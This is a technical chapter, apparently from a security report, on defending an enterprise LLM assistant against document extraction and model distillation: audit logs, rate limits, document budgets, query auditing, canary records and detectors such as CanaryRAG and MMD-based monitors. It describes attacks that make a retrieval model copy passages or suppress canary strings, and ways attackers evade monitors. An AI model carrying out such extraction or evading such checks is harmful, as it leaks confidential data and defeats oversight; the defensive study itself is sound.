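Crosby and Wallach offer another option for routine expiry, in which the log operator deletes entries that a fixed rule no longer protects and keeps enough of the tree to prove that it deleted no others. In a test that kept the events from a single server, they removed 98.08% of the events and 95.1% of the tree's nodes. Before deletion, auditors have to finish any checks that rely on heads from the stretch being deleted, because the operator can't produce the proofs afterwards.

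Anyone who can destroy keys can also destroy evidence, so the firm should require two people for each destruction, record it as a new log entry, and suspend it for accounts under investigation. Otherwise an insider could take the merger files and then ask the firm to erase the queries as personal data. Whether a regulator will accept destroying a key as erasure is a legal question.

### Entries that nobody wrote

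These proofs concern only entries that the system has already written. They can't show that it wrote an entry for every request, or that an entry was true. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces a message in which Kelsey similarly warns that the kind of log he designed with Schneier is no use if the machine is already untrustworthy when it records an event.

Cosigned tree heads can be used to partly check an entry's timing. If witnesses cosigned one tree head at 10:00 and another at 10:05, and an entry is only in the later tree, the log service added it between those times. An entry timestamped 09:05 that was added to the tree at 17:00 needs an explanation.

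Search results can also be incomplete. If an auditor asks for every answer longer than 5,000 text tokens, the log service could return 380 of the 400 and attach a valid inclusion proof to each. Crosby and Wallach solve this by storing a summary in every node of the tree. Here, each node would hold the length of the longest answer beneath it. The service may skip a branch only if that length is 5,000 or less, and the auditor can check every skipped branch. This proves that the results include every matching entry in the log, provided the recorded lengths are correct.

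Counters help find entries that never reached the log. Suppose the load balancer numbers each request before passing it to the gateway. If the log contains requests 58,213 and 58,215 but not 58,214, someone has to explain the gap. The gateway shouldn't assign the numbers, because an engineer who alters its code to skip an entry could make it skip the number too.

A counter at the load balancer misses requests that reach the model by another route, so the firm still needs to compare its log with the supplier's bill. It should compare text-token counts as well as the number of requests. Suppose the engineer's altered code logs all 120 queries but records a harmless answer of 400 text tokens in place of each 2,000-token one. The number of requests matches, but the supplier has charged for 192,000 more text tokens than the log contains.

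That discrepancy is less than 0.6% of the firm's daily output of about 34 million text tokens, so a comparison of daily totals could easily miss it. Matching each log entry to the supplier's record of the same request would reveal it, if the supplier provides records that detailed.

Auditors can also send test queries from ordinary accounts and demand an inclusion proof for each. If the system loses 1% of entries at random, 300 test queries have a 95% chance of exposing the loss (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). This method is good at finding faults, but it would miss an engineer whose code leaves out only their own queries.

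Reconciliation works because different people control the records. A firm that runs its own model has no supplier's bill to check its logs against, so it needs a separate team to run the model servers and keep an independent count. If the same engineer can change the load balancer, the gateway and the model servers, all three counts can agree and still be wrong.

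## Rate limits and volume budgets

A prompt log only shows what a caller has already taken. To stop an extraction partway, the gateway has to compare each caller's running total with a limit. A rate limit usually caps the total per minute, while a volume budget caps it over a longer period, for example by limiting how many distinct documents a caller may retrieve in a month.

### The token bucket

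The token bucket is a common algorithm for enforcing rate limits. Juniper, a network equipment maker, describes each token in the bucket as a credit, which is a clearer name because these tokens are unrelated to access tokens or text tokens.

Each caller has a bucket that holds at most b credits and refills at a steady rate r. Each request uses one credit. If the bucket is empty, the gateway refuses the request or delays it. Credits that arrive when the bucket is full are lost.

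With a capacity of 10 and a refill rate of 2 a minute, a clerk returning from lunch can send 10 queries at once and then one every 30 seconds. In an hour, the clerk can send at most 10 + 2 × 60 = 130. In general, at most

b + rt

requests pass in time t. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a textbook chapter, proves this by tracking the credits left in the bucket. If the bucket starts full and N requests have passed by time t, it holds b + rt − N credits. This can't be negative, so N is at most b + rt. Any overflow only lowers the number that can pass.

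Because of the b in this formula, a bucket with a capacity of 200 that refills at 200 a day lets 400 requests through in the first 24 hours. Fixed daily quotas can also allow twice the limit within 24 hours. Google resets the daily quotas for its Gemini API at midnight Pacific time, so a caller can use one full quota just before midnight and another just after. To enforce a strict limit of 200 in any 24 hours, the gateway has to store the times of the caller's last 200 requests.

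A gateway can also require a credit from each of two buckets for each request. The textbook chapter pairs a small bucket that limits the peak rate with a larger, slower-filling one that limits the average. For the clerk, the first might hold 10 credits and refill at 10 a minute, and the second might hold 200 and refill at 200 a day. Over 30 days, the first bucket alone would allow up to 432,010 requests, and the second alone up to 6,200.

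### What current services count

Model providers enforce several limits at once, and a request fails if it exceeds any of them. The table draws on Anthropic's *Rate limits*, OpenAI's *Rate limits*, Mistral's *Usage limits* and Google's documentation for the Gemini API.

| Service | Short periods | Longer periods | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Requests, input text tokens and output text tokens per minute | Spending per month | Organisation, with optional lower limits per workspace |
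| OpenAI | Requests and text tokens per minute | Requests and text tokens per day; usage per month | Organisation and project |
| Google | Requests and input text tokens per minute | Requests per day | Project |
| Mistral | Requests per second, text tokens per minute | Text tokens and spending per month | Workspace |

If all 2,000 employees of the example firm share one service account, they share one allowance. OpenAI advises its customers to set a daily, weekly or monthly limit for each user, with a hard cap or a manual review for anyone who exceeds it. Firebase, Google's app development service, lets developers set per-user limits, according to Google's *Rate limits and quotas*.

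The per-minute limits mainly measure load on the provider's servers. For most models, Anthropic doesn't count cached input, because it takes less work to process. A customer with a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute can therefore send 10 million if 80% of them come from the cache. Providers also have separate limits for batches, which they process with less urgency. One Anthropic batch can contain 100,000 requests, so a gateway that counted each batch as one request would miss nearly all of them.

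Spending limits are better at catching distillation than document theft. Suppose a supplier charges $25 per million output tokens. A distiller who wants 100,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each would pay $2,500 for the output. Anthropic's lowest standard tier allows 400,000 output tokens a minute for Claude Opus 5.5, so the distiller could generate the answers in just over four hours under that limit alone. But the tier also caps spending at $500 a month, so the job would take five monthly allowances unless the distiller moved to a higher tier or used five accounts.

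At the same prices, a query like the one in the earlier log entry, with 3,900 text tokens in and 420 out, costs 3 cents. Retrieving all 100,000 of the firm's documents in 20,000 such queries would cost $600, a quarter of the firm's normal daily bill. A budget in dollars doesn't account for how sensitive the retrieved documents are.

### How long an extraction takes

Suppose each fetch brings up a random document from a collection of n. One fetch misses a given document with probability 1 − 1/n, so m fetches all miss it with probability (1 − 1/n)^m, which is close to e^(−m/n). The expected share of the collection retrieved after m fetches is therefore

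1 − e^(−m/n)

To reach 90%, m must be n × ln 10, or about 230,000 fetches for the firm's 100,000 documents. At 5 documents per query, this takes about 46,000 queries.

| Goal | Queries | At 60 a minute | At 200 a day | Ten accounts at 200 a day each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, random retrieval | 13,900 | 3.9 hours | 69 days | 7 days |
| 90%, random retrieval | 46,100 | 12.8 hours | 230 days | 23 days |
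| 99%, random retrieval | 92,100 | 25.6 hours | 461 days | 46 days |
| 100%, no repeats | 20,000 | 5.6 hours | 100 days | 10 days |

Real searches return the same documents more often than random retrieval would, because some documents match many questions and others match almost none. Zhang and colleagues' long run covered 83.7% of a small collection after up to 30,000 fetches, whereas random retrieval would have covered more than 97%. But an attacker with a list of file names could get close to the last row by asking about five files at a time. The firm should plan for that row, because the others apply only if the attacker is inefficient.

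A limit of 60 queries a minute protects the servers well enough, since they fail when too many requests arrive at once, but it barely protects the documents, because the damage from a theft depends on the total taken. Tightening the per-minute limit doesn't help much. Restricting a user to 200 queries evenly spaced over an eight-hour day would allow one every 2.4 minutes, which would block an employee who asked a follow-up question after 20 seconds. A daily or monthly budget allows the follow-up and still caps the total.

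### A budget in distinct documents

A caller limited to 200 queries a day can still retrieve 1,000 documents if each query returns five new ones. The firm can instead limit how many distinct documents each caller retrieves. Honest employees often return to the same files, so this limit can be much tighter without disrupting their work.

The firm has to set the budget from its own logs. Suppose 99% of employees in those logs retrieve fewer than 900 distinct documents in any 30 days, and the firm sets the budget at 1,000. A thief using one account with access to the whole collection would then need about eight years to retrieve everything, however efficient the queries. An employee who can open only 3,000 documents could retrieve all of them in just over 60 days.

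A caller can still retrieve the first 1,000 files in a few minutes, which is enough for someone who wants only the 300 files on a merger. The firm can deduct 10 credits for each merger file, so that an ordinary budget covers at most 100 of them, and give the merger team a larger allowance. The gateway should also count distinct passages rather than whole documents, because otherwise a caller could read a 300-page report using only one credit.

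The gateway should deduct the credits after the search and before the model receives the documents. It must check the balance and deduct in a single step. If a caller with 5 credits left sends 100 queries at once, and the gateway checks the balance for all 100 before deducting anything, it can release 500 documents.

Budgets for output tokens are harder to enforce because nobody knows the length of an answer in advance. OpenAI sets aside tokens based on the request's length or the maximum answer length the caller asked for, whichever is greater. Anthropic counts output tokens as the model produces them. Setting tokens aside can lead to refusing a caller who would have stayed within the limit, while counting them during generation can leave an answer unfinished.

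### Callers, teams and the whole firm

The allowances of separate accounts add up. *RFC 2211* (Wroclawski, 1997), an internet standard for reserving network capacity, combines several senders' token buckets by adding their refill rates and capacities. Ten accounts therefore have ten times the allowance of one and can finish the same work in a tenth of the time.

A shared team budget reduces this advantage. In a team of 20, individual budgets of 1,000 documents add up to 20,000. Because colleagues read many of the same files, the team may normally retrieve only 4,000 distinct documents in 30 days. With a team budget of 5,000, a thief with all 20 accounts could take at most 5,000 documents instead of 20,000. But a shared budget would also let one thief or badly written script use up everyone's allowance, so the security team should get an alert well before that happens.

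A firm-wide budget has to be much looser, since 2,000 people's ordinary work may already cover a large part of the collection. Someone who spreads an extraction over many teams can stay under every budget, and catching that requires linking the accounts.

Agents need to share the budget of the person they work for. If every agent started with its own 1,000 credits, an employee could start ten agents and get 10,000. The access token that names both the agent and the user lets the gateway count the agent's usage against the user's budget as well.

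Anthropic's *Rate Limits API* lets software set and clear a workspace's limits. This is useful for keeping a gateway up to date, but an engineer with that access could clear a limit for an hour and then restore it. The firm's rule that the security team must approve raising a limit should therefore also cover the credentials for this API. The organisation's own limit still applies whatever the workspace limits are.

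### Limits that rise with trust

Providers set lower limits for new customers because they know little about them. A new organisation may start in Anthropic's Evaluation tier, with limits below the standard ones, which rise automatically as it builds a history of use. OpenAI raises limits according to how much a customer has paid. A customer who has paid $5 can use up to $100 of the API a month, and one who has paid $1,000 can use up to $200,000.

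Payment is weak evidence of who someone is, and $1,000 won't deter a company that wants to copy a competitor's model. A minimum account age is harder for an attacker to get around, because someone who needs 100 accounts has to open them months in advance and keep them all looking plausible, but it doesn't stop an attacker who steals an old account. Verifying the person or company behind each account makes it harder to open 100, as long as the provider keeps a record of the identities it has already seen. A sensible provider would require both a minimum account age and a verified identity before giving an account the highest limits.

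Inside a firm, credential strength is a better basis for setting budgets than account age, because new employees often read more in their first month than in any later one. The firm could give the full budget to callers whose access tokens are bound to a key, and a quarter of it to everyone else.

### Heavy users and exceptions

If 1% of the firm's employees reach their budget in a month, 20 people have to stop work or ask for more. Most of them will be doing honest work, such as a lawyer who is reviewing every supplier contract before an acquisition. If approval takes three days, the lawyer may paste the contracts into an assistant on a personal account instead.

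Rate limits annoy people more when they can't tell what the limits are. In a Google forum thread, *Hitting quota limit suddenly, have payment methods and everything setup*, a developer complained that the limits were restrictive for prototyping and that the documentation and dashboard gave different limits. In another thread, *Clarification on Gemini API Requests Per Day (RPD) Limits*, Pasaribu asked for exact daily limits to plan an application's capacity and was referred to the dashboard and documentation. Anthropic reports the remaining allowance with each response. This helps someone with a stolen key stay just below the limit, but they could also find the limit by hitting it once.

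An exception does the least harm if it is narrow. Someone on the security team might approve giving the lawyer 2,500 extra credits that work only for the supplier-contracts folder and expire after two weeks. Anyone who steals the lawyer's access in those two weeks can take at most 2,500 contracts on top of the ordinary 1,000 documents. Permanently raising the budget for all lawyers would be less work, but a thief could then take thousands more documents through any lawyer's account every month.

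For smaller overruns, the firm can let employees exceed their budget by 20% once a month if they type in a reason, which the security team reads the next day. An insider can make up a reason, but risks being caught if someone checks it with their manager.

### Refusals that reveal a secret

A budget that counts documents doesn't catch facts that users can infer by combining answers, when no single answer states them. Researchers have studied this problem in statistical databases, which hold private records but answer only questions about groups, such as a total or a maximum. A program called a query auditor checks each new question against all the earlier answers and refuses the question if the combination would reveal one person's value.

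Refusing a query can reveal the data that the refusal was meant to protect. Shmatikov's university lecture *Query Auditing* gives an example with three secret numbers. A caller asks for their sum, learns that it is 15, and then asks for the largest, which the auditor refuses to disclose. If the largest were 7, the auditor would have answered, because the caller still couldn't tell which number was 7. The answer would reveal an individual value only if the largest were 5, because then all three numbers must be 5. The caller therefore learns all three from the refusal.

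Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim proposed a remedy in *Simulatable Auditing* (2005). Their auditor uses only the questions and its earlier answers, not the secret data, to decide whether to refuse. The caller has the same information and could predict every refusal, so a refusal reveals nothing new. In the example, the auditor refuses to give the maximum whatever the numbers are, because for some possible numbers the answer would reveal them. *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge Based Security Policies* uses a similar rule, which requires that an answer be safe for every possible secret. Such a rule makes the auditor refuse many harmless questions. The auditor in *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* instead works out what each refusal reveals and accounts for it when checking later questions.

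If a clerk asks an assistant about a merger with a named company and it replies that the clerk may not see those files, the clerk learns that the files exist. If the assistant searches only documents the clerk may see, it gives the same answer whether or not those files exist. The amount a query deducts from the caller's budget should also depend only on the documents the caller receives, because a sudden drop in the remaining budget could reveal a hidden file.

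Permissions can't always stop someone from working out protected values from related unprotected ones. *Don't Be a Tattle-Tale* deals with this problem in databases. For example, a clerk who is allowed to see a department's total pay and every salary except the manager's can find the manager's by subtraction.

### Too many accurate answers

Adding small errors to the answers doesn't solve the problem if a caller can ask enough questions, as Dinur and Nissim (2003) showed in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020), in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, explain the result for a database with one secret bit per person. At the example firm, the bit could be whether someone is on the redundancy list. The attacker knows other facts about each employee and asks how many people in various groups are on the list.

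If every answer is within αn of the truth, where n is the number of people, an attacker who asks about every possible group can recover all but at most 4αn of the people's bits. With 2,000 employees and α = 0.05, each answer can be off by up to 100, but the attacker gets at most 400 people wrong.

The attacker picks any list that fits all the answers. If the list were wrong about more than 400 people, it would either wrongly include more than 200 or wrongly leave out more than 200. On the question about exactly that group, the true count and the list's count would then differ by more than 200. That is impossible, because both counts must be within 100 of the answer given and therefore within 200 of each other.

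Asking about every possible group drawn from 2,000 people would take 2²⁰⁰⁰ questions, too many to ask. Dinur and Nissim's second attack needs only a number of random questions roughly proportional to n, the number of people, but the errors in the answers must be well below √n, which is about 45 for 2,000 people. The attack doesn't work for every kind of question, and Cohen and colleagues note that a database can answer some simpler families, such as histograms, more accurately without this risk.

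They also describe how some of their team successfully attacked Diffix, a commercial system designed to prevent reconstruction. The US Census Bureau ran a larger demonstration on its own data in 2018, which led it to adopt differential privacy for 2020 census data.

### Privacy budgets and free text

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect an answer. A system that adds random noise is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible answers,

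Pr[answer to D is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[answer to D′ is in S]

A small ε means the answer looks almost the same with or without any one person's data. Privacy losses add up across answers, so ten answers at ε = 0.1 have a total ε of at most 1. The operator sets a limit on this total, called the privacy budget, and stops answering when the budget runs out.

For a simple count, a standard method adds noise with an average size of 1/ε, where ε is the amount of privacy budget spent on that question. If the firm splits a budget of 1 evenly over ten questions, each answer is off by about 10 people on average. If it splits the same budget over 2,000 questions, the average error is 2,000, as large as the whole staff. More careful accounting reduces the noise, but a fixed budget still limits how many accurate answers the firm can give.

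A privacy budget differs from a token bucket in two ways. It never refills, because the caller still has the old answers next month. A monthly document budget does refill, so it only slows a patient attacker, whose total retrievable volume, b + rt, grows without limit. A privacy budget also normally covers all callers together, because ten people with separate budgets could pool their answers.

All of this also applies to an assistant that answers questions by querying a payroll database. Putting an LLM between the caller and the totals doesn't make the totals safer, so the database needs its own privacy budget. When the assistant answers from documents instead, small disclosures still add up, but the formulas no longer apply. Choromanski and Malkin point out that Dinur and Nissim's attack works on a database of bits and questions about sums. They extend the attack, but a question about a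 contract has no numerical error to compare with √n. One answer can also quote an entire clause, so a thief doesn't need to reconstruct it.

Adding noise doesn't help much with such answers either, because a contract summary with a randomly altered price or date is wrong. The kind of auditor Kenthapadi and colleagues proposed would need a list of everything a reader could infer from a paragraph, and nobody knows how to write one. The number of distinct documents is a cruder measure, but a gateway can compute it.

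Differential privacy is easier to apply to memorised text if the developer uses it during training. This limits how much any single training record can affect the weights, and the guarantee holds however many queries users send afterwards. The noise this adds usually makes the model somewhat less accurate, and the guarantee is weaker for a secret that appears in many training records.

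## Detecting bulk extraction in a stream of queries

A budget of 1,000 distinct documents a month stops an employee who tries to take 5,000, but not one who takes 650 when the job needed 420. Permissions don't help either if the employee legitimately needs the information, as Caputo, Maloof and Stephens note in *Detecting Insider Theft of Trade Secrets*. The firm has to compare what each person takes with what their work normally requires. MITRE's *Insider threat detection* (2014) summarises a method the research organisation patented, which makes this comparison using the person's identity, past activity, place in the organisation and the information involved.

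### Signals in the log

The prompt log already contains enough for six signals, and each one has innocent lookalikes.

| Signal | During an extraction | Innocent work that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of queries or text tokens | Thousands of queries in a day | A month-end report; an agent stuck in a loop |
| Distinct documents | Nearly every fetch brings up a new file | A lawyer reviewing contracts before an acquisition |
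| Share of the index covered | Most of a folder within a week | A new employee learning the job |
| Similarity of successive prompts | One sentence repeated with a different name each time | A clerk checking renewal dates in 200 contracts |
| Working hours | Steady activity at 3 a.m. | Travel, night shifts, scheduled agents |
| Distance from peers | Files that nobody else in the same job opens | The team's only tax specialist; cover for a sick colleague |

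The detector should calculate, for each folder, the share of documents a user has retrieved. A thief who takes all 300 merger files has retrieved only 0.3% of the 100,000 documents in the firm's index, too small a share to stand out, but 100% of the merger folder.

A detector can measure how similar two prompts are by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. In the attack Qi and colleagues describe, each query combines text that steers the search, which changes every time, with a command to copy whatever the search finds. The repeated command makes successive prompts look alike even when their subjects are unrelated. An attacker who asks ordinary questions doesn't use such a command, so those prompts lack this source of similarity.

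A count of distinct documents misses someone who keeps returning to one file. *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) describes an attack that uses a few specific questions to work out whether a particular document is in the collection. The paper suggests, but does not test, a defence that watches each session for related questions that keep retrieving the same document, then asks the user to authenticate again or temporarily refuses to answer. An employee working through one difficult contract would produce the same pattern.

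Comparing users with their peers can reveal a thief whose totals look normal. Suppose the clerks in one team each retrieve about 400 documents a month, and one of them retrieves 450. That total is unremarkable, but if 300 of the 450 come from folders that no other clerk has opened, someone should ask why. Activity outside working hours has become a weaker signal now that employees leave agents running overnight. The firm can make it more useful again by giving each agent its own baseline, since the log records the agent and the user separately.

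### A cumulative-sum test for a slow insider

A patient insider never has a remarkable day. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which statisticians developed in the 1950s for factory quality control, adds up small excesses until they become noticeable:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k), with an alarm when S_t reaches h

Here x_t is the day's count, k is an allowance slightly above normal, and S starts at 0. Counts above k raise S and counts below k lower it. Because S can't fall below 0, an employee can't use a quiet month to offset higher counts later.

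Suppose a clerk at the firm normally retrieves 20 new documents a day, with a standard deviation of 8. A document counts as new if the clerk hasn't retrieved it in the past 30 days. The firm sets k at 24 and h at 40. On day 4, the clerk starts taking extra files.

| Day | New documents, x_t | x_t − k | S_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | −6 | 0 |
| 2 | 25 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 15 | −9 | 0 |
| 4 | 31 | +7 | 7 |
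| 5 | 34 | +10 | 17 |
| 6 | 27 | +3 | 20 |
| 7 | 36 | +12 | 32 |
| 8 | 22 | −2 | 30 |
| 9 | 33 | +9 | 39 |
| 10 | 35 | +11 | 50 (alarm) |

The busiest day, with 36 documents, is only two standard deviations above normal, so a daily threshold of three standard deviations would never trigger. At this pace the clerk would retrieve about 650 documents in a month, which is below the budget of 1,000. When the alarm triggers, the clerk has retrieved 218 documents in seven days instead of the usual 140, so the loss is about 78 documents.

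A standard approximation gives the average time to an alarm if daily counts are independent and follow a bell curve.

| Extra documents a day | Working days until an alarm | Extra documents taken by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 940 (a false alarm) | 0 |
| 2 | 140 | 280 |
| 4 | 38 | 150 |
| 8 | 10 | 80 |
| 16 | 4 | 60 |

With 2,000 employees, one false alarm per employee every 940 working days comes to about two a day. Raising h to 60 reduces this to roughly one every six working days, but an insider who takes 8 extra documents a day then goes undetected for about 15 days instead of 10. Real counts will produce more false alarms than this, because a project that starts on Monday usually raises the count for the rest of the week too.

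The test also depends on a baseline that the insider hasn't inflated. If the firm recalculates each person's normal level from the previous month, an insider can gradually raise their own k by taking one more document a day every few weeks. The firm can limit this by fixing the baseline for a year, or by capping how far anyone's k may rise above the typical level for their job.

### Canary records

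A canary record is a fake record planted in the data, such as a contract with a supplier that never existed. No legitimate task needs it, so retrieving it raises an alarm. Unlike the other signals, canary records don't require an estimate of normal work.

If the firm scatters c canary records at random and an extractor takes a random fraction f of the collection, the chance that the extractor has met at least one is about

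1 − (1 − f)^c

With 50 canary records, the chance of an alarm is 39% when the extractor has taken 1% of the documents, 64% at 2% and 92% at 5%. At the firm, 2% is 2,000 documents, so random placement mostly catches large sweeps. A thief who wants only the 300 merger files would probably never retrieve a canary record, because 50 spread randomly over 100,000 documents put an average of 0.15 in that folder. Placing ten in the merger folder would give an 89% chance of an alarm by the time the thief had taken a fifth of the files. The firm should therefore plant some in each valuable folder. It should also check that every employee has access to a few, because with random placement, about 22% of employees who can open 3,000 randomly chosen documents would not have access to any.

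Accidental hits are a bigger problem for an assistant than for a file server, because an assistant fetches a false contract whenever it resembles the question, while on a file server someone has to open it. If canary records came up as often as the average document, honest employees' 400,000 daily fetches would trigger 200 alarms a day. Making the records 100 times less likely to match an honest question would reduce that to two, but someone who extracts documents by asking honest-looking questions would then rarely retrieve them either. The 64% and 92% figures apply best to a thief who works through a list of files.

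The firm could instead raise an alarm only after a caller has retrieved two different canary records. One stray match then doesn't trigger an alarm, but the chance of an alarm falls to 26% for a caller who has retrieved 2% of the collection and to 72% for one who has retrieved 5%.

The list of canary records has to stay secret from engineers with the update role, who can read the index and could tell an accomplice which records to avoid. A field in the index marking the records as false would reveal them, so the security team can keep the list elsewhere and compare it with the document IDs in the prompt log. Ordinary employees' accounts should create the records at different times, since fifty contracts added by one account on the same afternoon would be easy to spot. Without a mark in the index, the search system can't filter out canary records, and their text may appear in an honest user's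 answer. Each record should therefore be harmless if somebody believes it, such as an expired contract rather than a false drug dose.

### Marking the retrieved text

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe CanaryRAG in *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game*. The system inserts random strings, called canaries, into every passage the search returns. A normal answer doesn't need to include these strings, so if one appears, the model is probably copying the passage, and the system stops the answer before that part reaches the user.

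An attacker who knows about this can tell the model to leave out odd strings or to encode its answer. CanaryRAG therefore runs the query a second time in parallel, with an added instruction to print the strings. If the model fails to print them, the user's query is probably suppressing them, and the system treats that as an attack too.

Xie and colleagues tested three retrieval systems with 500 passages each, against two attacks that could make up to 1,500 attempts. Without a defence, the attacks recovered between 49.6% and 97.4% of the passages. With CanaryRAG, they recovered between 0.2% and 8.8%, even though the researchers let each attack continue after its first detection. The parallel run matters most against attackers who adapt. It raised detection from 51.8% to 94.1% when they suppressed the strings, and from 23.4% to 95.6% when they disguised the output. It also increased computation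 to an average of 1.9 times that of the undefended system.

The false-positive rate was between 0.08% and 0.15% of harmless queries. At 80,000 queries a day, that would interrupt between 64 and 120 answers to harmless queries. The system also targets only large-scale copying. Xie and colleagues exclude targeted questions about individual facts because they consider them too inefficient for rebuilding a collection, but a thief who needs the price and closing date of one merger doesn't need the whole collection.

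### From PRADA to traffic windows

Distillation involves no protected documents, so detectors have to work from the queries alone. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes an early detector for models that classify images, such as handwritten digits. For each new image, the detector measures the distance to the most similar earlier image from the same client that the model put in the same class. Juuti and colleagues expected an honest client's distances to follow roughly a bell curve. The attacks of the time made synthetic images by changing earlier ones in fixed steps, which produced spikes at certain distances. After 100 queries, the detector starts calculating a standard measure of how closely the distances fit a bell curve, and raises an alarm if the fit is too poor.

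On handwritten digits, the detector caught all three attacks with no false alarms, counted per block of 50 queries. It caught two within 140 queries but needed 5,560 for the third, which began with thousands of random images. On traffic signs, which were harder, the setting that produced no false alarms missed one of four attacks. A stricter setting caught it but raised many false alarms when an honest client sent a series of photos of the same sign, as an approaching car would. Juuti and colleagues also estimated that an attacker could evade detection by adding dummy queries, with an overhead of at least three to ten times the original number.

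Later attacks such as KnockoffNets don't need synthetic images. They query a model with ordinary images from unrelated collections, and *D-ADD* (2025) found PRADA unsuitable for detecting them. On text, PRADA's original procedure flagged 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers, which is no better than guessing.

That result comes from Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, published in June 2026. Their own detector examines a window of 1,500 queries from one account or many, and tests whether the window as a whole differs from normal traffic. It converts every query to an embedding and calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the window and a sample of past harmless queries:

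MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are different queries from the window, and y and y′ are different queries from the harmless sample. The function k measures how close two embeddings are, from 1 for identical ones down towards 0:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

The width σ sets how quickly closeness falls with distance, and Liu and colleagues average the results for four widths. Suppose two harmless queries have an average closeness of 0.40. For a harmless window, all three averages should be about 0.40, so the total is about 0.40 + 0.40 − 0.80 = 0. If a distiller's queries have an average closeness of 0.55 to each other and 0.38 to harmless queries, the total is 0.55 + 0.40 − 0.76 = 0.19.

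The detector compares 1,000 pairs of harmless samples and sets the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of their scores. This would normally give a false-positive rate of about 5%, and the measured rate was 5.3% when each window was compared with a single harmless sample. The rate in the main experiment was much lower because averaging over 20 samples removes much of the random noise from the score.

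That experiment used fourteen pairs of attacker and normal traffic. The detector flagged 0.3% of harmless windows and 100% of windows that contained only attack queries. Liu and colleagues also report an average detection rate of 90.5% across five mixtures, weighted equally.

| Attack queries in the window | Windows detected |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% | 100% |
| 50% | 100% |
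| 100% | 100% |

The average depends on which shares the researchers tested, so an operator should look at the row closest to its own traffic. Results at 5% ranged from 4% to 100% across the pairs. The attacks that were hardest to detect used sentences based on Wikipedia against a service that normally answered questions about similar text.

In thirteen of the fourteen pairs, the normal queries came from benchmark datasets such as film reviews or quiz questions. The other pair used real chatbot conversations, all about medicine. A commercial endpoint that serves programmers, students and lawyers has much more varied traffic, which could make an attack harder to distinguish. The next section discusses this further, along with a later retest.

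Detection is also weaker with smaller windows. In a test on five of the pairs, detection at a 5% share fell from 74.4% with 1,500 queries to 1.2% with 100. An employee who sends 40 queries a day would need almost two months of working days to fill a 1,500-query window. The firm could still test its combined traffic, which fills 53 windows a day. A script that sends one query a second around the clock would make up about half of that total, but the employee's 40 queries would be 0.05% of it and almost certainly escape notice. Zhao and colleagues warn that extraction methods need fewer and fewer queries, which gives detectors like this one less data.

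The harmless sample also has to be free of attack queries. When they made up 1% of the sample, detection at a 5% attack share fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. When they made up 5% of the sample, the detector flagged 62.7% of harmless windows. A distiller already active while the operator collected the sample could spoil the detector unintentionally.

When attackers chose their queries to resemble normal traffic, detection at a 5% share fell from 84% to 70%, but the copied model's accuracy also fell, from 76.4% to 67.4%. Liu and colleagues tested only one such case, and they acknowledge that a stronger attacker might do better.

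### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a detector checks each employee once a day and wrongly flags 0.3% of the innocent ones. Liu and colleagues report a 0.3% rate per window of 1,500 queries, so their result doesn't show that any detector achieves this rate per employee per day. With 2,000 employees, the firm gets six false alarms a day, or 1,500 in a year of 250 working days. If one insider is active for 20 days that year and the detector flags 90% of those days, it also produces 18 true alerts. About one alert in 84 is therefore true.

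A second signal removes most false alerts only if the innocent work that sets off the first rarely sets off the second. Suppose the second signal flags 80% of the insider's days and 2% of innocent ones, and the firm acts only when both signals agree. If innocent work sets off the two signals independently, false alerts fall from 1,500 to 30. But the lawyer reviewing contracts before an acquisition sets off the volume, distinct-document and coverage signals all at once. If 30% of the innocent people flagged by the first signal also set off the second, 450 false alerts remain.

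The last column of the table assumes that human reviewers clear 95% of the false alerts and mistakenly clear 10% of the true ones.

| Rule | False alerts a year | True alerts a year | Share that are true | Share after human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First signal only | 1,500 | 18 | 1% | 18% |
| Both, with shared causes | 450 | 14 | 3% | 37% |
| Both, with unrelated causes | 30 | 14 | 32% | 90% |

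The firm should therefore pair signals that have different innocent explanations, such as a cumulative-sum alarm and a canary record. Pairing may lose a few true alerts, but catching the insider on one of the 20 days may be enough. Reviewers can clear many false alerts using information outside the log, such as a list of who is working on the acquisition. At 15 minutes each, six alerts a day take reviewers an hour and a half.

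Published results from real organisations are scarce. *ELICIT* (Maloof and Stephens, 2007) describes a system built at MITRE to find insiders who look at information outside their duties. The system detected 84% of them with a false-positive rate of 1.5%, and flagged 23 of 1,548 users a day. Since 1.5% of 1,548 is 23, nearly everyone it flagged on a typical day must have been innocent. The same rate would give the example firm 30 false alarms a day.

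Google reports much better results in *Facade* (2024) for a system that helps protect the company from insiders. The system learns from ordinary access logs, without examples of attacks, and evaluates each action by who has used the resource before and what the person's peers do. It then filters and groups the results by how similar the people and resources are. Google claims an "extremely low false positive rate", but it was assessing its own system. The system covers cloud documents, database queries and requests to internal services, and nobody has shown that it would do as well on prompts to an assistant.

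Much of the newer research uses simulated companies because real insider cases are rare and confidential. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a synthetic benchmark, assumes that no single signal is sufficient and that a detector must connect evidence from different systems over several days. It also criticises CERT, the most widely used simulated dataset, for omitting social engineering (tricking an employee into helping an attacker) and the logs of identity providers (services that sign employees in to many systems at once). A detector that does well on CERT may therefore never have been tested on a theft that began with social engineering.

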